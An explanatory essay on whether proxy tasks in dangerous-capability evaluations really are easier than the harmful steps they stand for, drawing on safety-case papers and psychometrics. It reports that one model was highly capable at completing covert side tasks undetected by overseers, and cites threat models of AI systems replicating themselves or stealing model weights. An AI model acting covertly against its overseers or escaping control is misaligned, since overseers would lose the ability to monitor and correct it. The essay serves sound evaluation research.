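# Are proxy tasks really easier than the harmful steps they stand for?

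## How does failing a test task become evidence that a model is safe?

Before releasing their most capable models, AI developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and their results influence whether the developer releases the model and with what protections. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

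An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to cause which harm, and through what steps. One threat model might describe a criminal who looks for a flaw in a power company's software, writes a program to exploit it and then works through the network toward the machines that control the supply. Each real action in that sequence is a harmful step. Evaluators cannot reasonably test the harmful steps themselves, since breaking into a real power company is a crime and a successful test of weapon-making would be a disaster. So they write proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable substitutes for the harmful steps. A practice server with a planted flaw can stand in for the power company, and a virology quiz can stand in for some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

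When a model does badly on proxy tasks, its developer would like to conclude that it cannot carry out the harmful steps either. This is called the inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires, even without safeguards. The argument assumes that the proxy tasks are easier for the model than the harmful steps, but the people who choose the tasks mostly judge difficulty by what humans find hard.

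### The argument, premise by premise

Later work builds on the form of the argument in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured rationale for believing that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and such cases have long been familiar in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety Cases* sorts these rationales into four families: inability, control (the model could not do the harm given the restrictions around it), trustworthiness (it could, but it would not) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in that order as models grew stronger.

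Inability is the simplest of these and also a very demanding claim. It has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The argument has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker on the developer's behalf, has worked out strategies by which users or the model itself could bring about an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the model.
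2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on them, for example by training it further on demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning of this sort reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or as others modify it.
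6. The red team is competitive enough with real users, and with the model, at thinking up strategies.

Most of these premises concern whether the model's failure is genuine and lasting, or whether the red team has missed a strategy that attackers could find. Only the second premise, that the proxy tasks are easier than the harmful steps they stand for, connects the test to the real world. Without it, the other five show only that a model fails some test tasks.

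Much of the argument depends on this premise, but it gets little support. Clymer and colleagues write that the proxy tasks are "intended to be such that" failure on them rules out the strategies. Read literally, this describes the red team's intention, and it could be true even if the team had chosen the tasks badly. Their discussion explains why a direct test would be dangerous and gives basic questions about bioweapon development as an example of a substitute. They examine fine-tuning much more closely, listing four ways it might fail to bring out an ability and calling for research on the assumptions behind it. They give no such list for the choice of proxy tasks.

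Their own examples help to show what is at stake.

| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Example proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with the model's help | A terrorist asks AI chatbots for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development |
| AI systems gain destructive power on their own | They support and copy themselves online until they have built up significant funds | Use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs |
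| AI systems steal the weights (the learned parameters) of stronger, misaligned AI systems | They break into the laboratory's servers over the network | Spot weaknesses in a login system, given a list of the relevant information |

All three proxy tasks look easier than the strategies beside them, and for a person they surely are. But they look easier for different reasons, so "if it cannot do this, it cannot do that" means something different in each row. The login task is a simplified version of part of a real break-in, with the relevant information already collected. Opening a Mechanical Turk account is a step in only one way of earning money online, and a model that gets stuck on the sign-up form might still be able to sell software. The quiz samples knowledge that good instructions for a terrorist would presumably draw on, but taking it isn't a step in the strategy, and the table gives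 no evidence on whether a model that scores 45% could still produce usable instructions. Clymer and colleagues offer the table only as an illustration, so not much should depend on the particular entries.

They rate arguments of this kind as strong in the confidence they could give, provided the developer can show a margin of safety, meaning that the harm would require much harder tasks than the model can do. They rate the same arguments as weak in how far they extend to more powerful systems. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in the table, so the developer could no longer argue that it lacks them.

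### A template for cyberattacks

Eight months later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked the scheme out in detail for one domain in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In a plain-language account of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute's staff write that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability evaluations as grounds for safety. The template was meant to make the argument explicit.

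The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down until evidence can support each piece. It sets aside wholly new kinds of attack, because nobody can write proxy tasks for them in advance, and relies on monitoring after release to catch them. Goemans and colleagues divide the familiar kinds of attack into what they call risk models, which are threat models made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

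The proxy tasks chosen for that threat model are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. This takes real security skills and is easy to grade, because the solver either has the string or does not. One set of challenges covers finding vulnerabilities (which file contains the flaw, and which code in it), and another covers exploiting them. The pass marks are based on human skill, and to set them, evaluators would ideally measure how non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices perform with only internet search. If the model does not raise non-experts to at least the apprentices' level, it does not provide the uplift that the threat model describes.

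The template relies on two rankings of difficulty. The first places proxy tasks below real ones, so that a model that cannot solve the challenges cannot help much with real infrastructure. The second ranks threat models against one another. A developer cannot test every threat model, so Goemans and colleagues ask it to evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the model cannot manage these, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern.

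The second ordering usually goes unremarked, though it is at least as strong an assumption as the first. It assumes that all cyberattack tasks fall on a single scale of sophistication and that an AI model masters the less sophisticated ones first. People need years of training to find flaws in a large body of code and rather less to write a deceptive email, but a developer would have to check whether the same order of difficulty holds for a given model. The uncertainty in the two orderings also compounds. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false and leave probabilities for later work. But if a developer is 90% confident in each ordering and the two are independent, it can be only 81% confident that both hold, even before accounting for doubts about the tests themselves.

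The template also has a gap in how it treats proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues define them as feasible tasks on which performance correlates with performance on the real capability, but later call them adequate if a score below the threshold *implies* that the threat model is of no concern. Correlation doesn't guarantee this, because it describes a population and allows exceptions. School marks correlate with later income, for example, but a person with poor marks isn't necessarily poor. With a proxy task, a single exception means that the developer concludes a model cannot do a harmful step when it can.

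They suggest two ways to close the gap. The challenges might resemble steps that the attack requires, or they might strongly predict success. If a challenge resembles a required step, failing it comes close to implying that the attack would fail, whereas a strong predictor is still only correlated with success. For evidence, they propose experiments with people and expert estimates of how well a given attacker would do, both of which measure difficulty for humans. They also mention testing how accurately someone can forecast a model's results under new conditions, which is their only suggestion that directly examines which tasks are harder for models.

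Goemans and colleagues raise two objections to their own choice of proxy tasks. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model happens to do badly on, and adding up scores might hide interactions between skills. They do not raise the possibility that a model finds the practice challenge harder than the real break-in. The AI Security Institute is more cautious about the argument as a whole. It considers the template good and indicative for models with low enough capability, but thinks confidence should fall as scores approach the danger thresholds, partly because doubts about whether the tests represent real capabilities then matter more.

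### Success on the proxy as a necessary condition

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the requirement without qualification. It lists the assumptions that must hold if regulation is to rely on evaluations. One of them, proxy task validity, is that a system that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the more complex dangerous task. If the system could cause the harm by a route the evaluators did not foresee, failing the proxy is little evidence that it is safe.

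None of the three proxy tasks in the table above meets this standard. A person can write instructions without passing a quiz, make money without opening a Mechanical Turk account, and break in with a stolen password without finding a flaw in the login system.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify the assumption for misuse by people, if its evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might exploit a weakness in a way no human would, without the skill that the proxy measures. The distinction is reasonable, but it probably overstates how well the assumption can be justified for misuse. Evaluators who understand an attack as well as the attacker does know which steps it needs, but they may not know which of those steps are hard for a language model,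 and a criminal can use a chatbot for only the steps that are easy for it.

Barnett and Thiergart find a related assumption about order in how developers plan for future models. Developers look for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. Some of these sequences seem predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart say there are generally no good methods for establishing that one capability will arrive before another. They recommend that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and halt development where the justification is inadequate.

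### Where inability claims stand in late 2026

Developers have given up the inability argument in some domains and kept it in others. Cyberattack is the clearest case where they have given it up. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to levels of capability. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The case for releasing it rests on the model's training, its resistance to manipulation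 and the monitoring around it. The August announcement shows that the burden of proof lies with the developer, who loses the inability argument once it can no longer rule out the ability, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

Anthropic takes a similar position on cyberattacks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to everyone.

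Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes the models have the ability and relies on protections. The proxy tasks no longer offered reassurance there, since Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where 0.80 marks notable capability, and 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. For novel weapons, Anthropic still claims inability. The threshold is whether the model can functionally replace the scarce specialists such a project would need, and Anthropic judges that it cannot, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that take expertise to catch.

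The evidence for this is mixed. Biology experts rated the model's uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet rated any model at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In a planning exercise on crop disease, however, all teams had the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with specialists from that of generalists. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. The exercise involved only five biologists, so it is weak evidence either way. In an independent review, MCNAIR noted how much the determination depends on such human-intensive evaluations.

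In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, Mowshowitz objects instead that the definition of the threshold had narrowed to cover only substituting for scarce human expertise, which excluded other methods. This is the same problem as Barnett and Thiergart's unforeseen route, but here it comes from the wording of the threshold.

Anthropic has also begun to doubt individual proxy tasks, including one that tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well short of the level for even low concern. But Anthropic takes little comfort from this failure, because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. It plans to retire the test.

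The claim looks weakest for automated AI research. Anthropic holds that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its research staff and that AI has not brought a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Neither point is a failed proxy task. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the results to be very informative. That leaves few failures to reason from. In November, Anthropic again judged the threshold uncrossed, this time for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he accepted the parallel one on novel weapons. He cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

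Another inability claim concerns the model's own conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their overseers unnoticed. A few weeks later, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, though it did not think this raised the overall risk. Here the model being tested is also the possible attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart could see no way to justify the proxy assumption in that situation.

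## What must be true for failure on the proxy to imply failure on the harmful step?

A proxy task can be easier than a harmful step in at least three senses. The step might include the proxy. Every solver who can do the step might also be able to do the proxy, even though neither is part of the other. Or it might just be that more solvers succeed at the proxy than at the step. How much a developer can conclude from a model's failure on the proxy depends heavily on which of these is true. Psychometricians, who design and analyze tests of mental ability, worked out most of these differences long before anyone tested a language model.

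### What each sense of "easier" allows

Suppose an attack can work only if the attacker finds one particular flaw in a program, and the proxy task is to find that same flaw in the same program. Completing the step then includes completing the proxy, so no solver can have a higher chance of completing the step than of completing the proxy. This follows from logic, without data about people or models, and would apply even to an AI system unlike any that exists today. But proxies rarely have this relation to the step. A practice server only resembles the real target, which may have another way in. Even where the relation holds, the model's success rate on the proxy only limits its success rate on the step. A model that finds the flaw in 10% of attempts might complete the step in up to 10% of attempts, so an attacker who made ten independent attempts could have up to a 65% chance of succeeding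 at least once.

By contrast, only observation can support the claim that every solver who can do the step can also do the proxy. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace the idea to Walker, who proposed in 1931 that someone who can answer a harder question should also be able to answer easier ones on the same topic. A set of questions that fits this rule is called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who developed the idea in the 1940s.

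*Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) illustrates such a scale with an invented survey of 100 people and six political activities. Fifty people vote for sheriff, 47 for a representative and 45 for president, while ten go to party meetings, five campaign and two run for office. Six yes-or-no answers allow 64 combinations, but only seven occur, because everyone who does a rarer activity also does all the more common ones. So anyone in this group who doesn't vote for sheriff doesn't run for office either, although it is logically possible to run without voting.

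With a Guttman scale, one failure is enough for the inability argument, provided the solver belongs to the population in which the pattern holds. A candidate who had just moved to the county and missed the deadline to register as a voter would break the pattern, and a new kind of AI model might break a pattern that held for all earlier ones. A developer could use a Guttman scale to argue that the proxy is necessary in Barnett and Thiergart's sense, but the evidence would cover only solvers that someone had already tested.

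Goemans and colleagues define proxies by correlation, which can be low even when failure on one task always implies failure on another. Voting for sheriff and running for office correlate at only about 0.14, because so few people run, yet nobody who didn't vote ran. Standard statistical methods also work badly on such data. Van Schuur found that factor analysis, a technique for finding the traits behind a set of answers, split the six activities into two groups. Leaving out the three rarest activities raised the usual measure of a test's reliability from 0.84 to 0.98. A developer who kept only the proxies that correlate strongly with one another might therefore discard the hardest ones, which are probably the closest to the harmful step.

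In the weakest sense of "easier", the proxy only has a higher average success rate, so failing it need not imply failing the harmful step. Suppose 100 solvers attempt both tasks, and 60 succeed at the proxy and 30 at the step. All 30 who completed the step could be among the 40 who failed the proxy. Solvers who failed the proxy would then have a 75% success rate on the step, compared with 30% overall. Real skills usually overlap far more than this, but the averages don't guarantee it. A much easier proxy guarantees some overlap but doesn't remove the problem. If 90 of the 100 succeed at the proxy, at least 20 of the 30 who completed the step must have done both, but all ten who failed the proxy might still be able to do the step, and the inability argument is about those ten.

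Most measurements of human difficulty are averages over people. To draw a conclusion about one AI model from them, a developer also needs an assumption about how success on one task relates to success on another.

### Failures as evidence of ability

To predict performance on a harmful step from performance on a proxy, a developer needs a relationship very like the one the Danish statistician Georg Rasch found between reading texts, which he describes in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977). In 1951, the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 young adults who had struggled with it at school. They had read harder texts as they improved, so Rasch could not just compare their error counts. In January 1952 he had about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts aloud, and found that a child's errors on one text were roughly proportional to their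 errors on the next. He could therefore assign one number to each text and another to each child, and use them to predict how a child would do on a text they had never read.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, used a related formula. In modern notation it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

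Statisticians call this the Rasch model, though "Rasch's formula" avoids confusion with AI models. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the solver's ability and the task's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Both are measured in logits, a unit of log-odds. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. If a harmful step is two logits harder than a proxy, a solver who does the proxy half the time will complete the step about 12% of the time, and one who does the proxy 90% of the time will complete the step about 55% of the time.

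Van Schuur writes the formula with an extra constant that sets how sharply success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. As that constant grows without limit, Rasch's formula turns into a Guttman scale, where a solver always succeeds if ability exceeds difficulty and always fails if it falls short. At ordinary values, the outcome depends partly on chance, so one failure is weak evidence. A solver whose ability is one unit above the proxy's difficulty still fails it 27% of the time.

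Many failures are much better evidence than one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model succeeds on a certain kind of proxy task 10% or 50% of the time. A single failure favors the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1, but 18 failures in 20 attempts favor it by nearly 1,600 to 1.

Failure on a proxy is evidence about the harmful step only because it is evidence of low ability. The relevant assumption is what Sijtsma and Junker call local independence, which means that once we know a solver's ability, their other answers don't help us predict the next one. Rasch pointed out that answers to different questions can still be strongly correlated under this assumption, because the people taking the test may differ a lot in ability. A failed proxy therefore lowers the estimate of the model's ability, and with it the predicted chance of completing the harmful step, but doesn't itself obstruct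 that step.

This chain breaks if something other than the measured ability affects success. Sijtsma and Junker's examples include solvers who learn during the test and solvers with special knowledge of particular questions. An AI model might have such knowledge of a harmful step if its training data included a published description of the flaw the attacker wants to exploit. A low score on practice servers would then be a poor guide to its chances against a target with that flaw.

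A test that a model almost always fails can show that its ability is low, but is bad at showing how low. This is a problem for the inability argument, which relies on tests that the model mostly fails. On the measure of statistical information that Sijtsma and Junker give, a proxy that a solver completes half the time contributes 0.25 units of information about ability, compared with 0.09 for one it completes 10% of the time and about 0.01 for one it completes 1% of the time.

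### When the order is the same for everyone

If Rasch's formula holds, a task that is harder for one solver is harder for all of them, because a solver's ability is the same number whichever task they attempt. Psychometricians call this property invariant item ordering, an item being a test question or task. The term comes from Sijtsma and Junker's *A survey of theory and methods of invariant item ordering* (1996). Sijtsma and Hemker (1998), in *Nonparametric polytomous IRT models for invariant item ordering*, define it formally. A set of k items has an invariant ordering if one can number them so that

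E(X₁ | θ) ≤ E(X₂ | θ) ≤ … ≤ E(Xₖ | θ) for every θ,

where θ is ability and E(X | θ) is the average score on an item among solvers of that ability. When the only scores are right and wrong, this average is just the chance of success.

Invariant ordering relaxes a Guttman scale to allow for luck. A solver may fail the proxy and still complete the step, but no solver has a better chance at the step than at the proxy. If the step is two units harder under Rasch's formula, then when a solver succeeds at only one of the two tasks, that task is the proxy 7.4 times as often as the step, whatever the solver's ability. Roughly one in eight of these split results will therefore violate the ordering even though the ordering is sound, and any count of violations across models has to allow for that.

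Which task is easier can vary between solvers when success depends more strongly on ability for some tasks than for others. For example, a proxy might have difficulty 0 and a harmful step difficulty 1, with ability mattering four times as much for the step (slopes of 0.5 and 2 in the formula). A solver of ability 0 completes the proxy 50% of the time and the step 12% of the time. A solver of ability 3 completes the proxy 82% of the time and the step 98% of the time, so the step is easier for the stronger solver. A proxy could have such a gentle slope because its instructions are ambiguous or its software crashes often, so that skilled solvers fail it nearly as often as unskilled ones.

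Partial marks make it harder to establish that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for all solvers. Sijtsma and Hemker examined the main statistical models for items with several possible scores and found that the best-known ones do not guarantee this invariant ordering. Among the models that specify the exact shape of the curves, only two rather restrictive ones do. In one of their examples, two tasks are worth two points each. The points have difficulties of −1 and 1 on the first task, and −2 and 2 on the second. Solvers with an ability below zero score higher on the second task because its first point is easier to get, while solvers above zero score higher on the first. An evaluator who gives a model partial credit on a long exercise therefore cannot assume that average scores rank the exercises in the same order for weak and strong models.

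Psychometricians have mostly worried about a different problem, that the order of difficulty can change between groups of people. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) gives the usual criterion, that an item is free of differential item functioning if the curve linking ability to success is the same in every group. If the curves differ, the item is harder for one group than for people of equal overall ability in another.

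The words "of equal overall ability" are essential because they separate differential item functioning from what Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call impact, which is a difference in how well two groups do. If an AI model is worse than professional hackers at every security task, that is impact, and low ability explains it. If the model does worse on capture-the-flag challenges than people who match it on other security tasks, the challenges function differently for models and people. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, described a way to look for this using an existing statistical method. In its usual form, a researcher sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of getting the item right within each band.

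### Two successes in twenty

Suppose a developer gives a model 20 proxies that people find equally hard, and it solves two. Its success rate is 10%, or log-odds of about −2.2 (odds of 1 to 9). If the proxies have a difficulty of 0 on the human scale, the model's ability appears to be −2.2. If people find the harmful step two units harder than the proxies, the model's log-odds on that step should be about −4.2, or a 1.5% chance of success.

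Now suppose that the proxies are three units harder for this model than the human scale implies, perhaps because they require it to operate awkward software, while the harmful step is as hard as the scale implies. The model's real ability is then about 0.8, since 0.8 − 3 gives the same log-odds of −2.2 on the proxies and the same two successes. Its log-odds on the harmful step are 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is about a 23% chance of success.

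The table gives the result for shifts of various sizes, and for an attacker who can make ten independent attempts.

| Extra difficulty of the proxies for the model | Chance of completing the step in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| −3 units (easier than for people) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.64 units | 2.8% | 25% |
| 1 unit | 3.9% | 33% |
| 2 units | 10% | 65% |
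| 3 units | 23% | 93% |

Every row is consistent with the same two successes in 20. The score depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the proxies' difficulty, so a weak model facing ordinary proxies gets the same result as a stronger model facing proxies that happen to be unusually hard for it.

Further testing with the same kind of proxy would not separate them either. With 20 proxies, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.75, and the ordinary margin of error puts the model's chance of success on the harmful step between 0.3% and 6% if there is no shift. With 200 proxies and the same success rate, the standard error falls to about 0.24, but a shift of three units would be just as large and would still go undetected. A developer who reports a narrow confidence interval has reduced the sampling error but not the larger uncertainty about the shift.

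If the shift affected only some of the proxies, the pattern of results might reveal it. Under Rasch's formula, only the number of proxies solved gives information about ability, so which ones the model solved can serve as a check on the human scale. If the model solves the two proxies people find hardest but fails the one they find easiest, the developer has reason to doubt that the scale applies. When all the proxies shift together, the results show no such pattern, and only a comparison with other kinds of tasks could reveal the problem.

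The step becomes easier for the model than the proxies only when the shift exceeds two units, but the risk rises well before that. At one unit, the proxies are still easier for the model, as the developer assumed, yet its chance of at least one success on the step in ten attempts has risen from 14% to 33%. A correct order alone guarantees only that the model's chance on the step is no higher than its 10% on the proxies. The low figures in the table also depend on the size of the gap in difficulty, so the estimate of that gap must hold for the model as well as for people.

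Whether a shift of three units is realistic is an empirical question. It would be enormous by the standards of educational testing. According to *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page from Winsteps, which makes a Rasch analysis program, the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, classes differential item functioning as moderate to large from 0.64 logits upward. But test publishers apply that standard to groups of people, who have a great deal in common, and it would be surprising if people and language models never differed by more. Even a shift of 0.64 nearly doubles the model's chance on a single attempt.

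The figures for ten attempts assume that the attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a particular fact, it will probably fail all ten times, and the 93% figure is too high. The assumption is more realistic for attackers who change their approach between attempts, though they may not get ten tries at a real target.

### Easier for whom?

Difficulty depends on the group of solvers as well as the task. People often describe it as a property of the task alone, which does little harm when the solvers are similar enough. Rasch wanted to know when this is justified. He used the term "specific objectivity" for comparisons between two tasks that come out the same whoever attempts them, and for comparisons between two people that come out the same whichever tasks they attempt. He wrote in *On Specific Objectivity* that where this fails, conclusions about people depend on which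 questions the tester happened to choose. Similarly, an AI model's apparent ability would depend on which proxies the developer chose.

Rasch tested this property even for children reading aloud. He grouped the children by their total number of errors and checked whether the relative difficulty of the texts changed between good readers and poor ones. He reports that his data passed "beautifully". That result supports a common scale for Danish schoolchildren in the years he tested, but it is not a good reason to expect the same scale to fit a speech synthesizer, which presumably has no more trouble with a long word than with a short one.

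In many threat models, the solver includes more than the AI model. For the non-expert attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template, what matters is what the person and the model can do together, and what they find difficult together. They add that an attacker with technical skills might build an agent around the model, which could be more capable than the same attacker using a chat window. They want evaluators to test that setup separately. A task may be hard for one of these solvers and easy for another.

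Even the logical version of the argument, in which the proxy is part of the step, can fail when the model works with a person. Suppose a harmful step has two necessary parts, such as getting through a sign-up form and writing a program. The model succeeds at the form 5% of the time and the program 80% of the time, while the person succeeds at the form 99% of the time and the program 1% of the time. If success on one part doesn't affect success on the other, the model alone completes the step in 4% of attempts and the person alone in about 1%. If each does the part they are better at, they complete it in about 79%. The model's failure on the form is good evidence about what it can do alone, but the developer would also need to know who else might fill in the form.

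## Where do models and humans disagree about what is hard, and why?

In the example of the 20 proxies, a shift of three logits between people and a model was enough to turn a reassuring result into a worrying one. The best evidence on whether shifts that large occur comes from harmless tasks that both people and models have attempted. On most of these, roughly the same things are hard for both. Large disagreements appear mainly when different kinds of task are compared, such as arithmetic and looking at pictures.

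### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve sorting a list or noticing that the event in the question never happened.

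The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, started with elementary mistakes by models that people had posted on social media after new releases, then wrote new questions that each test a single ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. For each question they wrote variants that changed the names, the order of clauses or the layout but not the logic, and kept those that at least one model also got wrong. Four people tried each original question without a calculator, search engine or AI. The team dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and many more after an audit for ambiguity. This left 136 sets, each with one original question and three variants.

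Every model attempted every question six times, also without tools. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 68.7%. Scores fall a lot if a model has to get all four versions of a question right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra then scores 92.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 drops from 91.2% to 63.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues then compared human and model accuracy by type of question. People were right 76% of the time on math and algorithmic questions, 77% on reasoning and language, and 84% on vision. Models showed the opposite order, with average accuracy falling from 98% on math to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost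 always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

In log-odds, the vision questions were about 0.5 logits easier than the math questions for people and about 2.3 logits harder for models. That is a relative shift of about 2.8 logits, close to the three in the earlier example. The figure is rough because people attempted 315 candidate questions, whereas the models' averages cover only the 136 that were kept. However, the five models that helped to select the questions showed the same order on all 315. The correlation is also imprecise, because there are only 19 categories and some contain only five questions. Its usual confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to −0.85.

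The way the team chose the questions is a bigger problem. Current models rarely fail at simple arithmetic, so a math question that some model gets wrong will probably have to be fiddly, and people make mistakes on fiddly questions too. For example, three of the four people left out or added a letter when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence. An ordinary question about a picture may be enough to make a model fail. The selection could therefore have made the math questions harder for people than the vision questions, even if people find math no harder in general. It is less likely to explain why the models did worst on vision, since the team required a model failure in every category.

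The exam is evidence that people and models can rank kinds of task in opposite orders. But a score of 98% on these questions is too high to be evidence that leading models cannot count.

### Failing one version and passing the next

If a model gets a question wrong because it lacks an ability, it should also get other versions of that question wrong. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency for this to happen. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between results on different versions of the same question was between 0.09 and 0.20. In most sets where these models made any mistake, they made mistakes on only one version and got the other three right on all six attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict standard on 80.5% of sets, compared with an expected 77.4% if its failures on different versions were unrelated.

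However, different models tended to fail the same variant of a question. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced only 11 failures in 324 attempts. The reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic, so something about that variant was hard for models in a way that people had not noticed.

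A model's failure on one proxy is therefore poor evidence about how it would do on even a near copy, let alone on a harmful step. But these are strong models that fail only occasionally. If a model fails dozens of varied proxies nearly every time, the weak correlation between versions undermines the evidence much less.

### Older models had almost no safe zone

Earlier work also found that capable models fail at easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text editing. For each kind of task, they chose a measure of human difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and calibrated it using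 people's estimates of how likely a person was to fail.

Within each kind of task, models got fewer answers right as the questions got harder for humans, and the correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM models on addition. But models still made errors on easy questions, except for GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions of any kind. A model could add two 50-digit numbers and then fail to add 3,913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

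These models did not use the extended reasoning or tools that current ones do, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Faulty test questions can also make models look worse than they are. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked 15 older benchmarks and found that in most of them, wrong or ambiguous questions caused more than half of the apparent failures. Some real failures remained. When asked which of two events came second, several leading models of early 2025 named the first more than 85% of the time.

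### Question by question

Zhou and colleagues studied trends across ranges of difficulty. Later work compares people and models on individual questions. This is closer to what a developer needs, because a proxy is an individual task.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard questions are for models and for students, using a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The exam boards had already tried the questions on students, with more than 300 medical students for each medical question. Li and colleagues treated 21 models as exam candidates and used Rasch's formula to estimate how hard each question was for them. This model difficulty correlated positively with human difficulty on all four tests, but the correlation never reached 0.4.

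The correlation was lowest for the medical exam, at 0.13, partly because the exam was too easy for the models. About three-quarters of its questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, which leaves little variation to correlate with how hard students found the questions. Even of the third that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 22% to 32% on the other three tests.

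Questions that students found easy but models found hard were very rare. Of the third of questions that students found easiest on each test, between 0% and 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. This supports the inability argument, at least for written exam questions, because a developer who picks a question that people find easy is unlikely to have picked one that most models find hard. A particular model could still find it hard.

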